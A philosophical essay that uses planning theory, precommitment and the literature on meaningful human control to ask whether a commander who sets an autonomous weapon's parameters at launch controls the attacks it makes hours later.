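# Controlling autonomous weapons in advance through plans, intentions and precommitment

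## What a commander decides before an autonomous weapon is launched

An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Armed forces want such weapons largely for conditions in which nobody could usefully direct each attack. For example, jamming or distance may cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, or events may move faster than a person can follow. People still make decisions about the weapon, but they make them before launch, when a commander sets its parameters. These are the limits and instructions under which it will operate, such as the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks.

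Whether those early decisions give the commander control over the later attacks is a question in the ethics and law of war, and also in an older part of philosophy that studies how a choice made at one time can govern what happens later. Philosophers call this kind of control diachronic, meaning that it is exercised in advance.

### The definition and the interval it leaves

States have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Many writers therefore start from the one in the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, which was adopted in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, after somebody has activated it, it can "select and engage targets" with no further action by an operator (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*,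 2023). In military usage, to engage a target is to carry out a sequence of actions that ends in an attack on it (CNAS, 2021). The sequence can include finding, tracking and identifying the target and timing the shot. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days. No new text seems to have appeared by early October, so the 2023 wording is probably still current.

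Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on what the operator does, and the Congressional Research Service stresses that it does not depend on technical sophistication. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that could already find and destroy enemy radar emitters in the early 1990s, arguably meets the definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The much newer Altius drones of the US company Anduril can reportedly run a whole mission alone, but in the field their operators have made the final decision on each target. Used this way, the Altius is a semi-autonomous weapon, the US Defense Department's term for one that attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

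The line between the two categories is blurry, partly because circumstances can change before a weapon reaches its target. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a specific formation of enemy tanks, which aerial reconnaissance found twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks in the area, it is doubtful that an operator selected those targets, even though nobody has changed the order.

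Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, points out that an autonomous weapon by definition takes some actions without human intervention between two times, t<sub>m</sub> and t<sub>n</sub>. The definition does not limit the length of this interval, which may be a second or two, when a ship's defences fire at an incoming missile, or most of a day. It also covers weapons that an operator can watch and override, and an operator who sees an attack coming and lets it go ahead has arguably made a decision about it. Without a radio link, the operator cannot watch or override the weapon, so humans must make all their decisions about the attacks before the interval begins.

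### Six hours over a rural square

Suppose a commander wants to stop an enemy's self-propelled artillery, heavy guns mounted on vehicles that can fire and drive off before anyone fires back. Her staff believe several are operating from a stretch of countryside. At six in the morning, she orders the launch of an autonomous weapon instructed to attack self-propelled artillery inside a square of 10 by 10 kilometres, for six hours, making at most four attacks. The weapon has no radio link, so she can't watch it or call it back after launch.

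Under the US definition this weapon is autonomous, not semi-autonomous, because the commander has named a type of target rather than a specific target group. The directive's examples of a specific target group all refer to a "particular" flight, formation or flotilla. Just Security infers from the repeated word that a class as broad as "any armored vehicle" would probably not count as one.

Sources disagree about how far off such weapons are. Ukrainian intelligence has described the V2U, a drone that Russia deployed in February 2025 and that can reportedly find, select and attack targets where jamming has cut all radio control. CSIS says in one passage that nobody has yet fielded a drone with complete autonomy, though Russia has come closest, but in another it describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems. The evidence supports calling the example realistic but not routine.

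The commander's order settles some matters and leaves others open.

| | Settled at launch | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Self-propelled artillery | Which vehicle |
| Place | A square of 100 square kilometres | Where in the square |
| Time | Six hours, from 06:00 to noon | At what moment |
| Number | No more than four attacks | Whether there are four, fewer or none |
| Surroundings | Countryside, as the commander understood it at 06:00 | Who is near the vehicle when the weapon attacks |

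The commander has mostly set limits. If the weapon works as its makers intended, it will not attack anything outside the square, make a fifth attack or continue into the afternoon. She has not chosen any specific target within those limits. Suppose the weapon detects a howitzer beside a barn at eleven o'clock and destroys it. At six, that howitzer may have been thirty kilometres away. The commander does not know that it exists, or that a family took shelter in the barn at ten.

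"Self-propelled artillery", in the first row of the table, is the commander's description of the target. The weapon works from sensor readings that its designers have associated with such vehicles, so the type of target is settled only as far as the recognition software identifies them correctly. The surroundings, in the last row, are open in a different way from the vehicle and the moment, which the weapon selects, because nobody selects the people in the barn, who will be close to the explosion through their own choices.

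### The demand for meaningful human control

*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report on United Kingdom policy towards autonomous weapons by Article 36, a British campaigning organisation. By May 2014 the phrase was a major theme of the United Nations talks on these weapons. It expresses the demand that people keep more than nominal control over the use of weapons. An operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light goes on makes a causal difference but lacks meaningful control, because he has neither the information nor the options to influence much. It is less clear what would be enough. After looking at how armed forces use existing weapons, Horowitz and Scharre propose that operators should make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon, that they should know enough about the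 target, the weapon and the context to be sure that their action is lawful, and that proper design, testing and training should make the weapon controllable. A commander could in principle meet all of these conditions at launch, although knowledge of the context is the part most likely to become outdated afterwards. The United States prefers to require "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase it has deliberately left vague because the right level varies with the circumstances. Scholars also disagree about when the human decision must be made. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) contrasts Roorda's view that correct planning under NATO's targeting procedures can preserve meaningful control with O'Connell and Asaro's insistence that a person must decide on each attack close to the time it happens.

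### Control, responsibility and permissibility

People often treat three questions about the attack at eleven o'clock as one: whether the commander controlled it, whether she is responsible for it, and whether it was right to launch the weapon at all. The answers can differ. The principle of meaningful human control, in the form that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take from Article 36, links the first two: humans should remain "in control of, and thus morally responsible for" the relevant decisions. The step from control to responsibility is easy to accept because control is one of the usual grounds for holding somebody responsible.

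Suppose the commander had launched a weapon she knew nobody had tested, and it strayed out of the square and hit a bus. She did not control that attack in any useful sense, but she is still to blame for it because she should never have launched the weapon. Now suppose an officer aims at a vehicle and fires because somebody is holding her child hostage. Her control over the shot is about as direct as possible, but she is not morally responsible under Devitt's conditions, which require that a person act without coercion, have the knowledge and capability to make the decision, and be able to reasonably foresee its consequences.

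Legal responsibility also depends on the branch of law. Strict liability, under which a person may owe compensation without being at fault, requires only a fairly simple causal connection to the harm. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that criminal law usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. The commander might therefore owe compensation to the family in the barn without being guilty of a crime against them, even though the facts about her control are the same in both proceedings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also warn that if a state simply appoints someone to answer for a weapon that person could not control, the arrangement may be unfair and courts may find it hard to enforce.

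Devitt instead suggests framing the debate around meaningful human *command*, under which a commander is responsible and accountable for how a technology is deployed without having constant direct control of it. She acknowledges that her chapter does not resolve the question of control. Her proposal is a sensible place to start for a military that wants clear lines of accountability, but it leaves open whether the commander controlled the attack at eleven. People do take responsibility for things they fail to control, as a dog's owner does when the dog bites someone.

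Permissibility differs from both. A commander who personally guides every shell onto a working hospital has excellent control and commits a crime. Conversely, it might be right to launch a weapon over which one has only loose control, for example if the guns in the square are about to shell a town and nothing else will reach them in time. Not everyone would allow that. Horowitz and Scharre describe a "maximalist" position on which an autonomous weapon should be illegal if it fails a separate standard of human control, even if its users could comply with all the existing laws of war. On the rival view, meaningful human control is a principle for designing and using weapons so that people can obey the existing rules, and it adds no new one. Even if control is a condition of permissible use, as the maximalist holds, we still need a way to tell whether the commander has control that doesn't depend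 on whether the launch was justified.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account of control, which sets two necessary conditions, shows the same separation. The "tracking" condition requires that the system be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The "tracing" condition requires that it always be possible to trace an outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. Tracing is mainly about responsibility, while tracking is closer to control in the everyday sense. As stated, tracking does not require anyone to make a decision at the moment of attack. It is still a demanding condition, because the weapon over the barn would have to detect the family and respond to their presence as the commander would want.

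### Intention, plan and precommitment

People often make decisions in advance. Someone who decides on Monday to phone her sister on Friday has a future-directed intention, which is an intention to do something later. She has settled on phoning, which is more than hoping or predicting that she will. She can still drop the intention, for example if she hears on Thursday that her sister is in hospital and needs to sleep.

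A plan joins several such intentions and leaves other decisions for later. A couple planning a weekend in another city may book train tickets and a room in advance, then choose restaurants after they arrive. The early choices limit the later ones but do not settle them. The philosopher Michael Bratman built his theory of intention on this feature of plans.

Precommitment means acting now so that one cannot, or will not, choose differently later. For example, a guest who gives the host her car keys when she arrives at a party expects her judgment to get worse later in the evening, so she makes it harder for herself to drive home.

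The commander's order is partly an intention, partly a plan and partly a precommitment. She intends the weapon to attack artillery, and her parameters form a plan with the details missing. By sending the weapon off without a radio link, she also loses the power to change her mind, though she may not have wanted that and may simply have expected jamming. In the everyday cases, the people who made the plans are still there to act on them. On Friday the woman with the telephone can take account of whatever she has learned since Monday, and the couple choose their own restaurant. In the square, a device fills the gaps in the plan for a commander who may be asleep by eleven o'clock.

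Whether a decision made at launch counts as control over an attack five hours later depends partly on what control means. Just Security holds that the operator of an autonomous weapon relinquishes control when the weapon is deployed, before it has selected a target. This treats control as the ability to intervene, a standard few people apply to other weapons. Horowitz and Scharre consider a fighter pilot who fires a missile at an aircraft too far away to see. They maintain that the pilot has meaningful human control, despite relying entirely on sensors and processors for the decision to fire and on computers to guide the missile, and most people would probably agree. However, the pilot chose a particular aircraft shortly before the missile struck, whereas the commander chose a type of vehicle, in a place, for a morning. It is not obvious whether the five-hour delay or the fact that she did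 not choose a particular howitzer does more to weaken her claim to have controlled what happened beside the barn.

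## How an intention for the future governs what a person later does

Most of the philosophy of control in advance deals with people who carry out their own decisions, which is an easier case than the commander's. In *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, Makowski (2016) considers Michael Bratman's planning theory the most influential account of that easier case. The theory, developed in Bratman (1987), treats intentions as elements of partial plans that organise what people do over time and with each other.

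Earlier philosophers had mostly started from actions. In Donald Davidson's 1963 account, a man raises his arm intentionally if he wants a cab, believes that raising his arm will get him one, and raises it for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records that Davidson later saw that this account has no obvious place for intentions about the future. A person may intend to write a book review before she has opened the book, when there is no action yet for her desires and beliefs to explain.

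An intention may be more than a desire combined with a belief about what one will do. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) points out that intentions have to fit together because people build plans out of them, whereas desires can conflict. For example, someone can rationally want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, even if she knows there isn't time for both. But if she *intends* to do both while knowing that she can't, something has gone wrong.

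### What an intention does before and at the time of action

Makowski takes three features of a future-directed intention from Bratman's book: it controls conduct, it resists reconsideration, and it leads to further reasoning.

Suppose a man at a conference intends to take a cab at six. When he sees it is six, he will normally go and look for one. If he only wished for a cab, he might not go, since he might also wish to stay and talk.

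Until six he treats the question of whether the cab is a good idea as settled. Bratman at first called this resistance to reconsideration inertia and later stability, and it comes in degrees. In a passage that Makowski quotes, one planner is inclined to reconsider if the world differs slightly from what he expected, and another would do so only for something like an earthquake. Even the stubborn one does not intend to go ahead "no matter what". *Reasoning with Unconditional Intention* (Gillessen, 2016) uses that phrase for the kind of intention people usually deny having.

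The intention also gives him something to work out, such as where cabs stop and when he must pack. Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) gives the example of a flight home to San Francisco on a Sunday evening. When he forms the intention, he has not decided when to leave his hotel or how to get to the airport. He fills in this partial plan as the time approaches. He must keep it consistent, both internally and with his beliefs about the world, and settle the means by the time he needs them. His plan is incoherent if he still intends to catch the flight but has not arranged how to get to the airport when he believes he must.

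The hotel has an afternoon limousine to the airport, but Bratman is meeting an old friend that afternoon, so he does not consider the limousine, even if it is cheap and comfortable. He chooses between a cab and a bus after the meeting, weighing speed and convenience against cost. Because of his earlier decisions, he has to choose a way to get to the airport, and he rules out the limousine before he compares the other options. Bratman calls this second effect a filter on options.

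The filter depends on Bratman's beliefs. If the friend cancels and Bratman hears about it in time, the limousine becomes an option again. The commander's square also resembles a filter, since it excludes all vehicles outside it without anyone weighing the merits of attacking them, but she can't revise it at nine o'clock.

### Two reasons for planning

Bratman gives two reasons why people make some choices in advance instead of leaving each one until they have to make it. The first is that deliberation takes time and effort, and people often have little of either to spare when they have to act. Someone who decides early can deliberate when she has time, and her thinking still shapes what she does later.

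The other reason is coordination. Bratman's wife can arrange to meet his plane because she can count on him to be on it, and he can agree to see the friend because he knows he will be in town until the evening. Planning is useful even when the options are equally good, because when he has no preference between two flights, his wife still needs to know which one to meet.

### When it is reasonable not to think again

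Plans would serve neither purpose if people kept reconsidering them. But the facts often change between the decision and the act, and it is not obvious why anyone should then stick to the decision. Davidson compared an intention to an interim report on what seems best given what one knows at the time. If the report turns out to be wrong, he saw no general reason to act on it.

Bratman thinks this comparison leaves out much of the pressure towards stability. He imagines that he has decided to go to the theatre instead of a piano concert. If he comes to believe that he can't get to the theatre, he has to reconsider, because nobody can rationally intend to do what she believes she can't do. If he hears that the play is even better than he thought, he needn't reconsider. In the harder cases between these, he might find that the tickets cost more than he expected, though he can afford them, or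 learn on the way that a string quartet is playing nearby. Bratman calls such discoveries prima facie triggers, which give him some reason to reconsider but don't oblige him to.

Even if he would choose the quartet on reflection, he may have good reason not to reconsider. He would have to find out where the concert is and whether it has seats left, and he might have to rearrange a dinner he had planned near the theatre. If he would enjoy the quartet only slightly more than the play, this trouble outweighs the gain, and he does better to carry on. His earlier intention therefore makes it reasonable for him to go to the theatre, even though he would reasonably have chosen the quartet if he had been deciding from scratch.

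People usually can't tell whether reconsidering an intention would be worth the trouble without doing much of the thinking they are trying to avoid. According to Bratman, they mostly don't deliberate about whether to deliberate, but rely on habits, such as a sense of which changes look like problems. Bratman therefore assesses the habits rather than each use of them. If a woman's habits of reconsideration serve her rational desires well enough in the long run, it is reasonable for her to follow them when they lead her to ignore, without reflection, a possible reason to reconsider. If she also had good grounds for forming the intention, it is reasonable for her to act on it. Even good habits will sometimes make her miss a better option.

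Her habits also matter to other people. Friends will make an effort to arrange lunch with her if they know she doesn't cancel whenever something more attractive comes up. She also needs to be able to rely on herself, because it makes little sense to give up her weekends to start a book if she expects to abandon it at the first difficulty. Makowski adds a further source of stability from Bratman's later work, the "snowball effect", in which acting on an intention makes continuing more sensible. For example, a traveller halfway to the coast is closer to the beach and further from the mountains she might have visited instead.

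This approach is open to an objection that J. J. C. Smart made to rule-based moral theories. Smart thought that if we justify a rule by its good consequences, it is "superstitious rule-worship" to keep the rule when breaking it would clearly have better ones. Bratman accepts that he faces the same difficulty with habits. His solution is to let habits govern only the less obvious cases. If it is obvious to somebody that she would do better to change her plan, even after counting the costs of reconsidering, she must reconsider unless she has a special reason to distrust her own judgment. This answers Smart, but it requires somebody who can recognize when a plan obviously needs to change.

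Bratman suspected that a different standard would suit artificial planners, because their designers could build in whichever strategy for reconsidering plans worked best in the long run, even if it sometimes made the machine keep to a plan that was plainly wrong at the time. A person who kept to such a plan would be ignoring her own better judgment, but a designer is only choosing a strategy for the system. Bratman had the system's efficiency in mind and did not discuss how its mistakes might harm other people, which would matter a good deal in choosing a strategy for a weapon.

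Makowski objects that Bratman pays too little attention to the planner's surroundings and gives more weight to persistence than to readiness for change. He proposes an additional norm of "plasticity", under which people should be ready to adapt their plans to their surroundings. This seems a fair criticism of Bratman's emphasis. His theory can accommodate the point, because a habit that works well in stable surroundings may do badly in changing ones, but he says little about how habits should differ between the two.

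### Why deciding does not supply a good reason

If deciding to do something gave a person a new reason to do it, she could make a foolish act sensible merely by deciding on it. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and most want to avoid it. On Bratman's view, a person's reasons for going to the theatre, for example, come from what she wants and believes, and her intention to go does not add to them. The intention instead provides what he calls "framework reasons", which help determine which options she considers. These reasons have force because planning as a whole helps her satisfy her desires.

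The effects of a decision can give the person who made it reasons to carry it out. If Bratman has told his wife which flight to meet, she will be waiting at the airport, and that is a good reason for him to catch it. But the reason is that she is waiting, and it would be just as good if she had misheard him and gone to meet a flight he had never intended to take.

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle separates the reasons for having an intention from the reasons for carrying it out. In the version that Bratman takes from Edward McClennen, a billionaire offers you a million dollars if at midnight you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon and are capable of going through with it. The toxin will make you sick but won't kill you. The money arrives in the morning, and you keep it even if you don't drink. By the afternoon, drinking can only make you sick. You can foresee this at midnight, which makes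 it hard to form the intention at all.

McClennen recommends being a "resolute chooser", who sticks to such plans because people who do so get the money. Bratman rejects this because by the afternoon, drinking the toxin would obviously be silly. The money was an excellent reason to intend to drink it, but never a reason to drink it. Bratman's rational planner therefore avoids the illness that the resolute chooser suffers, but also doesn't get the million dollars.

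Bratman later came to think that the general usefulness of planning does not fully explain why a person should respect her plans on a particular occasion. In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman (2017) argues that the norms of consistency and stability also track conditions of governing oneself, both at a given moment and over time. He describes the resulting view as a "modest plan conservatism", which gives existing plans some weight without implying that deciding on a bad act can justify it.

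### Ferrero's division of deliberative labour

A decision made on Monday is pointless unless it makes some difference on Friday, yet on Friday the person still seems to be in charge of what she does. Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, tries to explain how both can be true. He denies that a decision produces the later act without involving her judgment when she acts. He also distinguishes a decision from precommitment, which works by changing the situation she will face.

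Ferrero proposes that people divide the work of deliberation between earlier and later times. Suppose a woman looks through an auction catalogue and her bank statement at home, and decides to bid no more than £200 for a clock. At the auction the room is noisy and someone is bidding against her. She remembers her limit and stops at £200, relying on the thinking she did at home instead of working out again what the clock is worth to her.

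Her decision gives her what the philosopher Joseph Raz called an exclusionary reason, a reason to disregard certain other reasons. So she does not weigh the beauty of the clock against her limit. A command can also give someone an exclusionary reason, but its force depends on the legitimacy of the person who gives it. The force of her own decision depends on whether it is good evidence of what she would conclude now if she could think the matter through properly.

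Ferrero sets four conditions for relying on a decision in this way:

- The earlier self was not irrational or weak-willed when she decided.
- The conditions for deliberating have not improved since then in any relevant way.
- The earlier self decided from the standpoint, meaning the basic concerns and values, that the person has when she acts.
- The person can reasonably expect that she would reach the same conclusion if she deliberated under conditions as good as the earlier ones.

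The conditions concern what the woman would decide in the auction room if she could think as calmly there as she did in her kitchen, rather than what she would actually decide there, where she might well bid £400. An early decision is therefore most valuable when a person expects to be rushed or upset later.

If she looks inside the clock and finds that the mechanism is a modern replacement, she has learned something important that she didn't know at home, and she should set the old limit aside. But people often knowingly decide before they have considered everything relevant. In such cases, Ferrero argues, new considerations defeat the decision only if they leave the person in a better position overall to deliberate than she was before.

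The earlier self therefore has something like the authority of an expert, and the later self can reject it. Ferrero requires the later self to stay alert for at least the most obvious signs that the decision was mistaken or no longer applies. If somebody properly challenges her, she can't just answer that she has already decided. She may still miss a sign and carry out a bad decision. Ferrero considers this an unavoidable risk of delegation, because only constant checking would eliminate it, and then deciding early would save her no work. But if she accepted every past decision uncritically, she would be handing control to her past self.

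On Ferrero's account, a person who later simply follows through on her decision is still doing something, because she accepts the decision by refraining from questioning it. Bratman had described unreflective non-reconsideration as the absence of an action. Ferrero's description makes it easier to see why we would say that she is in control, since a person can refrain from questioning a decision only if she is able to question it.

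### Whether there is a problem of autonomy over time

Nefsky and Tenenbaum, in *Extended Agency and the Problem of Diachronic Autonomy*, believe that Ferrero and others are trying to solve a problem that does not exist. They describe someone who looks at a restaurant's menu over breakfast and decides to have an avocado burrito for lunch. At noon she walks there and orders it. The supposed problem is that her noon self appears to be obeying her morning self. If she avoids this by deciding afresh at noon, her morning decision has achieved nothing.

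David Velleman and Sarah Paul reply that a decision gives the later self a new reason to follow through, roughly that doing so preserves her autonomy or her ability to make decisions that she later carries out. Nefsky and Tenenbaum answer that she would then be eating the burrito partly to preserve that ability, although she chose it because it would taste good. They also doubt that new reasons protect her autonomy, since a robber who threatens to kill her gives her a reason to hand over her wallet but is still coercing her.

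They make a similar objection to Bratman's rule that a person must either change her assessment of the grounds for her intention or carry it out. This kind of rational pressure can also be manipulative. Suppose you plan to clean your house thoroughly, and I scatter my dirty laundry over the floor and block the exits so that you can't get rid of it. To be consistent, you must now either wash my clothes or give up your plan, so I have manipulated you while leaving your reasoning intact.

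Nefsky and Tenenbaum accept that Ferrero's account avoids the charge of coercion, but they object that his conditions are too strict for ordinary life. At noon the woman probably knows better than she did at breakfast what she would enjoy, and she may know that she often changes her mind about lunch. She still seems perfectly autonomous when she orders the burrito. She would also do nothing wrong by reconsidering on the way, since thinking about lunch may be no worse a use of her mind than humming a tune.

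Their own explanation is that the same person decided in the morning and ate at noon. The noon self could look like the morning self's puppet only if they were different people, which the philosophers who raise the problem do not believe. If she formed the intention freely, kept it, and acted because of it, she acted autonomously, whether she waited a second or a week. They allow for unusual cases, such as someone who decides to take tai chi classes and then loses all memory of the decision when a baseball hits her on the head. If she later remembers that she decided, but not why, and signs up on that basis alone, she is treating her past self much like an expert adviser. Normally a person does not need to consult her past self, because she still has the intention.

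Matthew Heeney's entitlement view lies roughly between these positions. On his view, a person who has kept an intention may by default act on it without first establishing that she deliberated well. Good grounds for doubt can remove this entitlement.

Nefsky and Tenenbaum seem to be right that people don't need a special reason to act autonomously on their own decisions. But a person can act autonomously on a decision that she should no longer have trusted. Ferrero's conditions may still be useful as a plausible test of whether she should have trusted it, especially when the decision is important.

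### A bonfire on Saturday

Because people's expectations are often wrong or incomplete, an intention has to both start an action and guide it as it happens. *Control*, a discussion of the practical functions of intentions, gives the example of someone who sets out to visit a colleague but may be wrong about which door is the colleague's, and so has to find the right one when she gets there.

In another case, a mistake would do more harm. On Sunday, a woman decides to burn a heap of hedge clippings in her garden at three o'clock the following Saturday. She warns her neighbours, who agree to keep their washing indoors, and her brother offers to drive over and help. She hasn't decided which side of the heap to light or what to light it with.

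By Saturday it has rained and the twigs are damp, so she fetches some firelighters. She is filling in her plan and doesn't need to reconsider it. Then her brother mentions that the council has started to collect garden waste for free. This might have changed her mind on Sunday, but everyone has now made arrangements, and she carries on without giving it much thought. Like the string quartet, this is a trigger she can reasonably ignore.

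She bends down to light the heap and sees a hedgehog asleep inside. She puts the matches away. She made no plan for hedgehogs on Sunday and didn't need to, because she has always cared about animals and can see at once that this one matters. On Bratman's account, it is now obvious to her that she should reconsider. On Ferrero's, she has learned something relevant since Sunday and can no longer expect to reach the same conclusion. She might leave the heap until spring, or burn some clippings from another part of the garden so that her brother's journey isn't wasted. Either way, she still aims to clear the garden but changes how or when she does it.

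She went to the heap with a box of matches on Saturday because of what she had decided on Sunday. The hedgehog survived because she looked, recognised that it mattered although no instruction covered it, and could still stop.

If she had not looked, she would have carried out her plan exactly and killed the animal. On Bratman's approach, whether she would have been unreasonable depends on whether not checking is a good habit, and it probably isn't for a heap that has stood in a garden for a week. But he judges habits by how well they satisfy the planner's own rational desires, so if she cared nothing for hedgehogs, the nest might give her no reason to reconsider. Bratman notes that most of what he says is compatible with other views of practical rationality, including views based on an objectively good life. His approach needs to be combined with a view of that kind if the interests of whoever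 is in the heap are to count whether or not the planner cares about them.

The planning theory gives good reason to think that an earlier decision can amount to control when a person carries out her own plan. The decision limits what she later considers and normally leads her to act when the time comes. She does not have to foresee everything that might happen, choose every detail in advance or go over her reasons again before she acts. But she is also there when the plan is carried out, so she can fill in the details and abandon the plan if she sees that it has gone wrong.

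## When a subordinate or a device carries out the plan

The woman with the bonfire carried out her own plan, but the commander leaves hers to a machine. She launches the weapon at six and does nothing more about the attack, and at eleven the weapon destroys the howitzer beside the barn. The planning theory can explain how her intention governs what she does herself that morning, for instance why she keeps her own troops out of the square until noon, but not how it could govern what something else does.

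### A decision and a lit fuse

The philosopher David Velleman contrasted a decision about the future with a lit fuse. *Three Ways of Spilling Ink Tomorrow* (Ferrero, 2006) develops the contrast with the example of a lecturer who wants to spill ink in tomorrow's class to illustrate a point about intentional action. She could decide to do it, and then spill the ink tomorrow because she still sees the point of doing so. Or she could take a pill that will make her arm jerk during the lecture and knock over the inkpot. If she changes her mind overnight, she will drop the decision, but the pill will still work unless she interferes with the mechanism, for example by moving the inkpot.

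By this test the six-hour weapon is like a fuse, because Ferrero's contrast depends on whether the person's own judgment still makes a difference at the time. If the commander concludes at nine that the attack is a mistake, her new judgment doesn't affect what the weapon does at eleven, and without a radio link she can't intervene. Unlike a fuse, the weapon responds to its surroundings, since it attacks only if its sensors detect something that looks like self-propelled artillery. But a thermostat also responds to its surroundings, and we wouldn't say that the householder makes a new decision each time the boiler comes on.

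Still, a quarry worker who has cleared the site and measured the charge controls the explosion well, although he can't stop it in the last few seconds. He knows before he lights the fuse what will explode, where and when. Any control the commander has over the attack must be more like the quarry worker's than like the lecturer's control over her own hand. But the commander knows much less than he does about what will happen.

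### Seconds and hours

MacIntosh (2021), in *Fire and Forget*, defends autonomous weapons by pointing out that a shooter cannot stop a bullet just before it hits and reconsider. If we allowed only weapons whose use someone could reconsider at the moment they kill, nobody could fire a gun. He describes several situations in which a person would do better not to reconsider. He argues that when someone reasonably expects to be in such a situation, a weapon that strikes after hours, days or years differs only in degree from one that strikes within seconds.

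The bullet example is a good answer to anyone who thinks that control requires the ability to intervene until the end. It supports the commander's case less well, because MacIntosh's claim depends on a reasonable expectation that nobody will need to reconsider, and that expectation is harder to justify the longer the weapon operates. Hardly anything relevant can change in half a second, but in six hours a family can move into a barn. MacIntosh accepts that a person has grounds to reconsider if she discovers that far more people will die than she predicted. If she can't recall a slow weapon, she may even have a duty to warn the target. He criticises landmines on similar grounds, because people lay them without any means of deactivating them when the war will predictably end and leave them in the ground. So duration matters on his own account, at least indirectly, and the difference between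 a bullet and a weapon that operates for hours can be large even if it is only one of degree.

MacIntosh also thinks that killing should be under the control of morality, whether or not a human makes the final decision. He would choose a good robot that would kill only the deserving over a bad person who would kill someone undeserving. If he is right, it may sometimes be permissible to launch a weapon that nobody controls, but it doesn't follow that the commander controls her weapon.

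To see whether the delay itself is the problem, suppose that she launches a slow missile at a particular railway bridge. It takes six hours to arrive, and she can't recall it. She doesn't know who will be on the bridge, but she has chosen the target, and nothing on the way will redirect the missile. Now suppose that she is looking at a crowded vehicle park and fires a weapon that, two seconds later, hits whichever vehicle first matches a pattern in its software. There is almost no delay, but she hasn't chosen a vehicle. She seems to have controlled which object the weapon struck in the first case but not in the second.

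At the bridge, later events can change how much harm the attack does. In the square, they also determine what the weapon attacks, since the howitzer becomes a target only if the weapon finds it there. A bullet is different because the shooter has already chosen her target, even if somebody then steps in front of it. This seems to be more than a difference of degree. The six hours matter mainly because they give such facts time to arise.

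But a commander can leave the target open and still have a good deal of control. If she knew that only one howitzer was in the square and that floods had cut every road out, an order to attack any artillery there would amount to an order to attack that one. Corn (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, compares the anti-personnel landmine with the Phalanx, an automatic system that intercepts missiles aimed at US warships. Later events determine the target of both, and neither can distinguish a lawful target from a civilian one. Many states have banned the mines, but the Phalanx has caused no comparable alarm. Corn argues that this is because something flying low and fast towards a warship at sea is very unlikely to be anything but an attack.

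The comparison suggests asking how many things that the commander would not want to attack could trigger the weapon or come close enough to be harmed. Over six hours in farmland, there could be quite a few. She may still have some control over the risk of this, even if she doesn't control whether it happens.

### A lieutenant in the square

Commanders already delegate life-and-death decisions to human subordinates. MacIntosh points out that they often can't tell in advance whom, when or how those subordinates will kill. Corn even describes the soldier as an "autonomous" weapon system. Training can't reproduce everything that happens in combat, so soldiers have to use their own judgment, and nobody can be certain that they will obey the law. Armed forces rely on training and responsible command to make obedience likely. Corn thinks that states should field autonomous weapons only once they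 can show that the weapons would obey the law about as reliably as soldiers do, or better.

But a good subordinate offers more than reliability. Suppose the commander sends a lieutenant into the square with a small team and some anti-tank missiles. Many Western armed forces say they practise mission command, a philosophy of Prussian origin in which a superior sets out what to achieve and subordinates work out how. It depends on the commander's intent, a concise statement of the operation's purpose, method and end state (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues 2026, in a chapter titled *Meaningful Human Command*, like Devitt's). Here the purpose might be to stop the guns from shelling a nearby town while its people leave that morning.

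At eleven the lieutenant finds the howitzer beside the barn and sees a child at the window. Her orders allow her to attack, but she waits for the gun to move away because she knows the commander is trying to protect families and would not want her to kill one. If she finds the crew has abandoned the gun, she may leave it alone. If her radio fails while other guns are setting up 200 metres outside the square to fire on the town, she may even cross the boundary to stop them.

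The planning theory can accommodate the lieutenant fairly easily. The commander's plan was partial, and she has adopted it, so she can fill in the details and reconsider them, as the woman did at the bonfire. The commander loses some predictability, because a weapon that works as designed will stay in the square, whereas a lieutenant might leave it for good or bad reasons. If control meant getting exactly the behaviour the commander specified, the weapon would provide more control. But the commander drew the square to protect the town, and the lieutenant can still act for that purpose when the order no longer serves it well.

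In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) discuss civilian AI agents, such as one that handles a researcher's correspondence. They note that people absorb an organisation's purposes through training and experience, and that a manager can ask a subordinate "do you see why this matters" and correct a misunderstanding. An AI agent has not learned a profession in this way, and a conversation is not guaranteed to change how it is disposed to behave. Baum and colleagues conclude that the person who delegates must make her broader reasons explicit before the agent starts work. She should also specify when it should hand a decision back to a human, but the weapon over the square has no link through which it could do so.

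### Mission command for machines

Hepworth and colleagues are more optimistic. They take the term "meaningful human command" from Devitt but base their version on mission command. A commander would state her intent in a form a machine can process, and the machine would choose the means within the bounds she set. They revise R. J. Bunker's 2020 assessment of how far the principles of mission command apply to machines.

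| Principle | Bunker's rating | Revised rating |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Depends on context | Yes, in a functional sense |
| Commander's intent | Depends on context | Yes |
| Mission orders | Depends on context | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Depends on context | Yes, within set limits |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

Disciplined initiative means acting independently to achieve the commander's goals while staying within her intent. Mutual trust involves shared experience, and each side must trust the other, which a machine can't do. This may not matter much for control, because the commander can have good reason to be confident in a weapon that has no attitude towards her.

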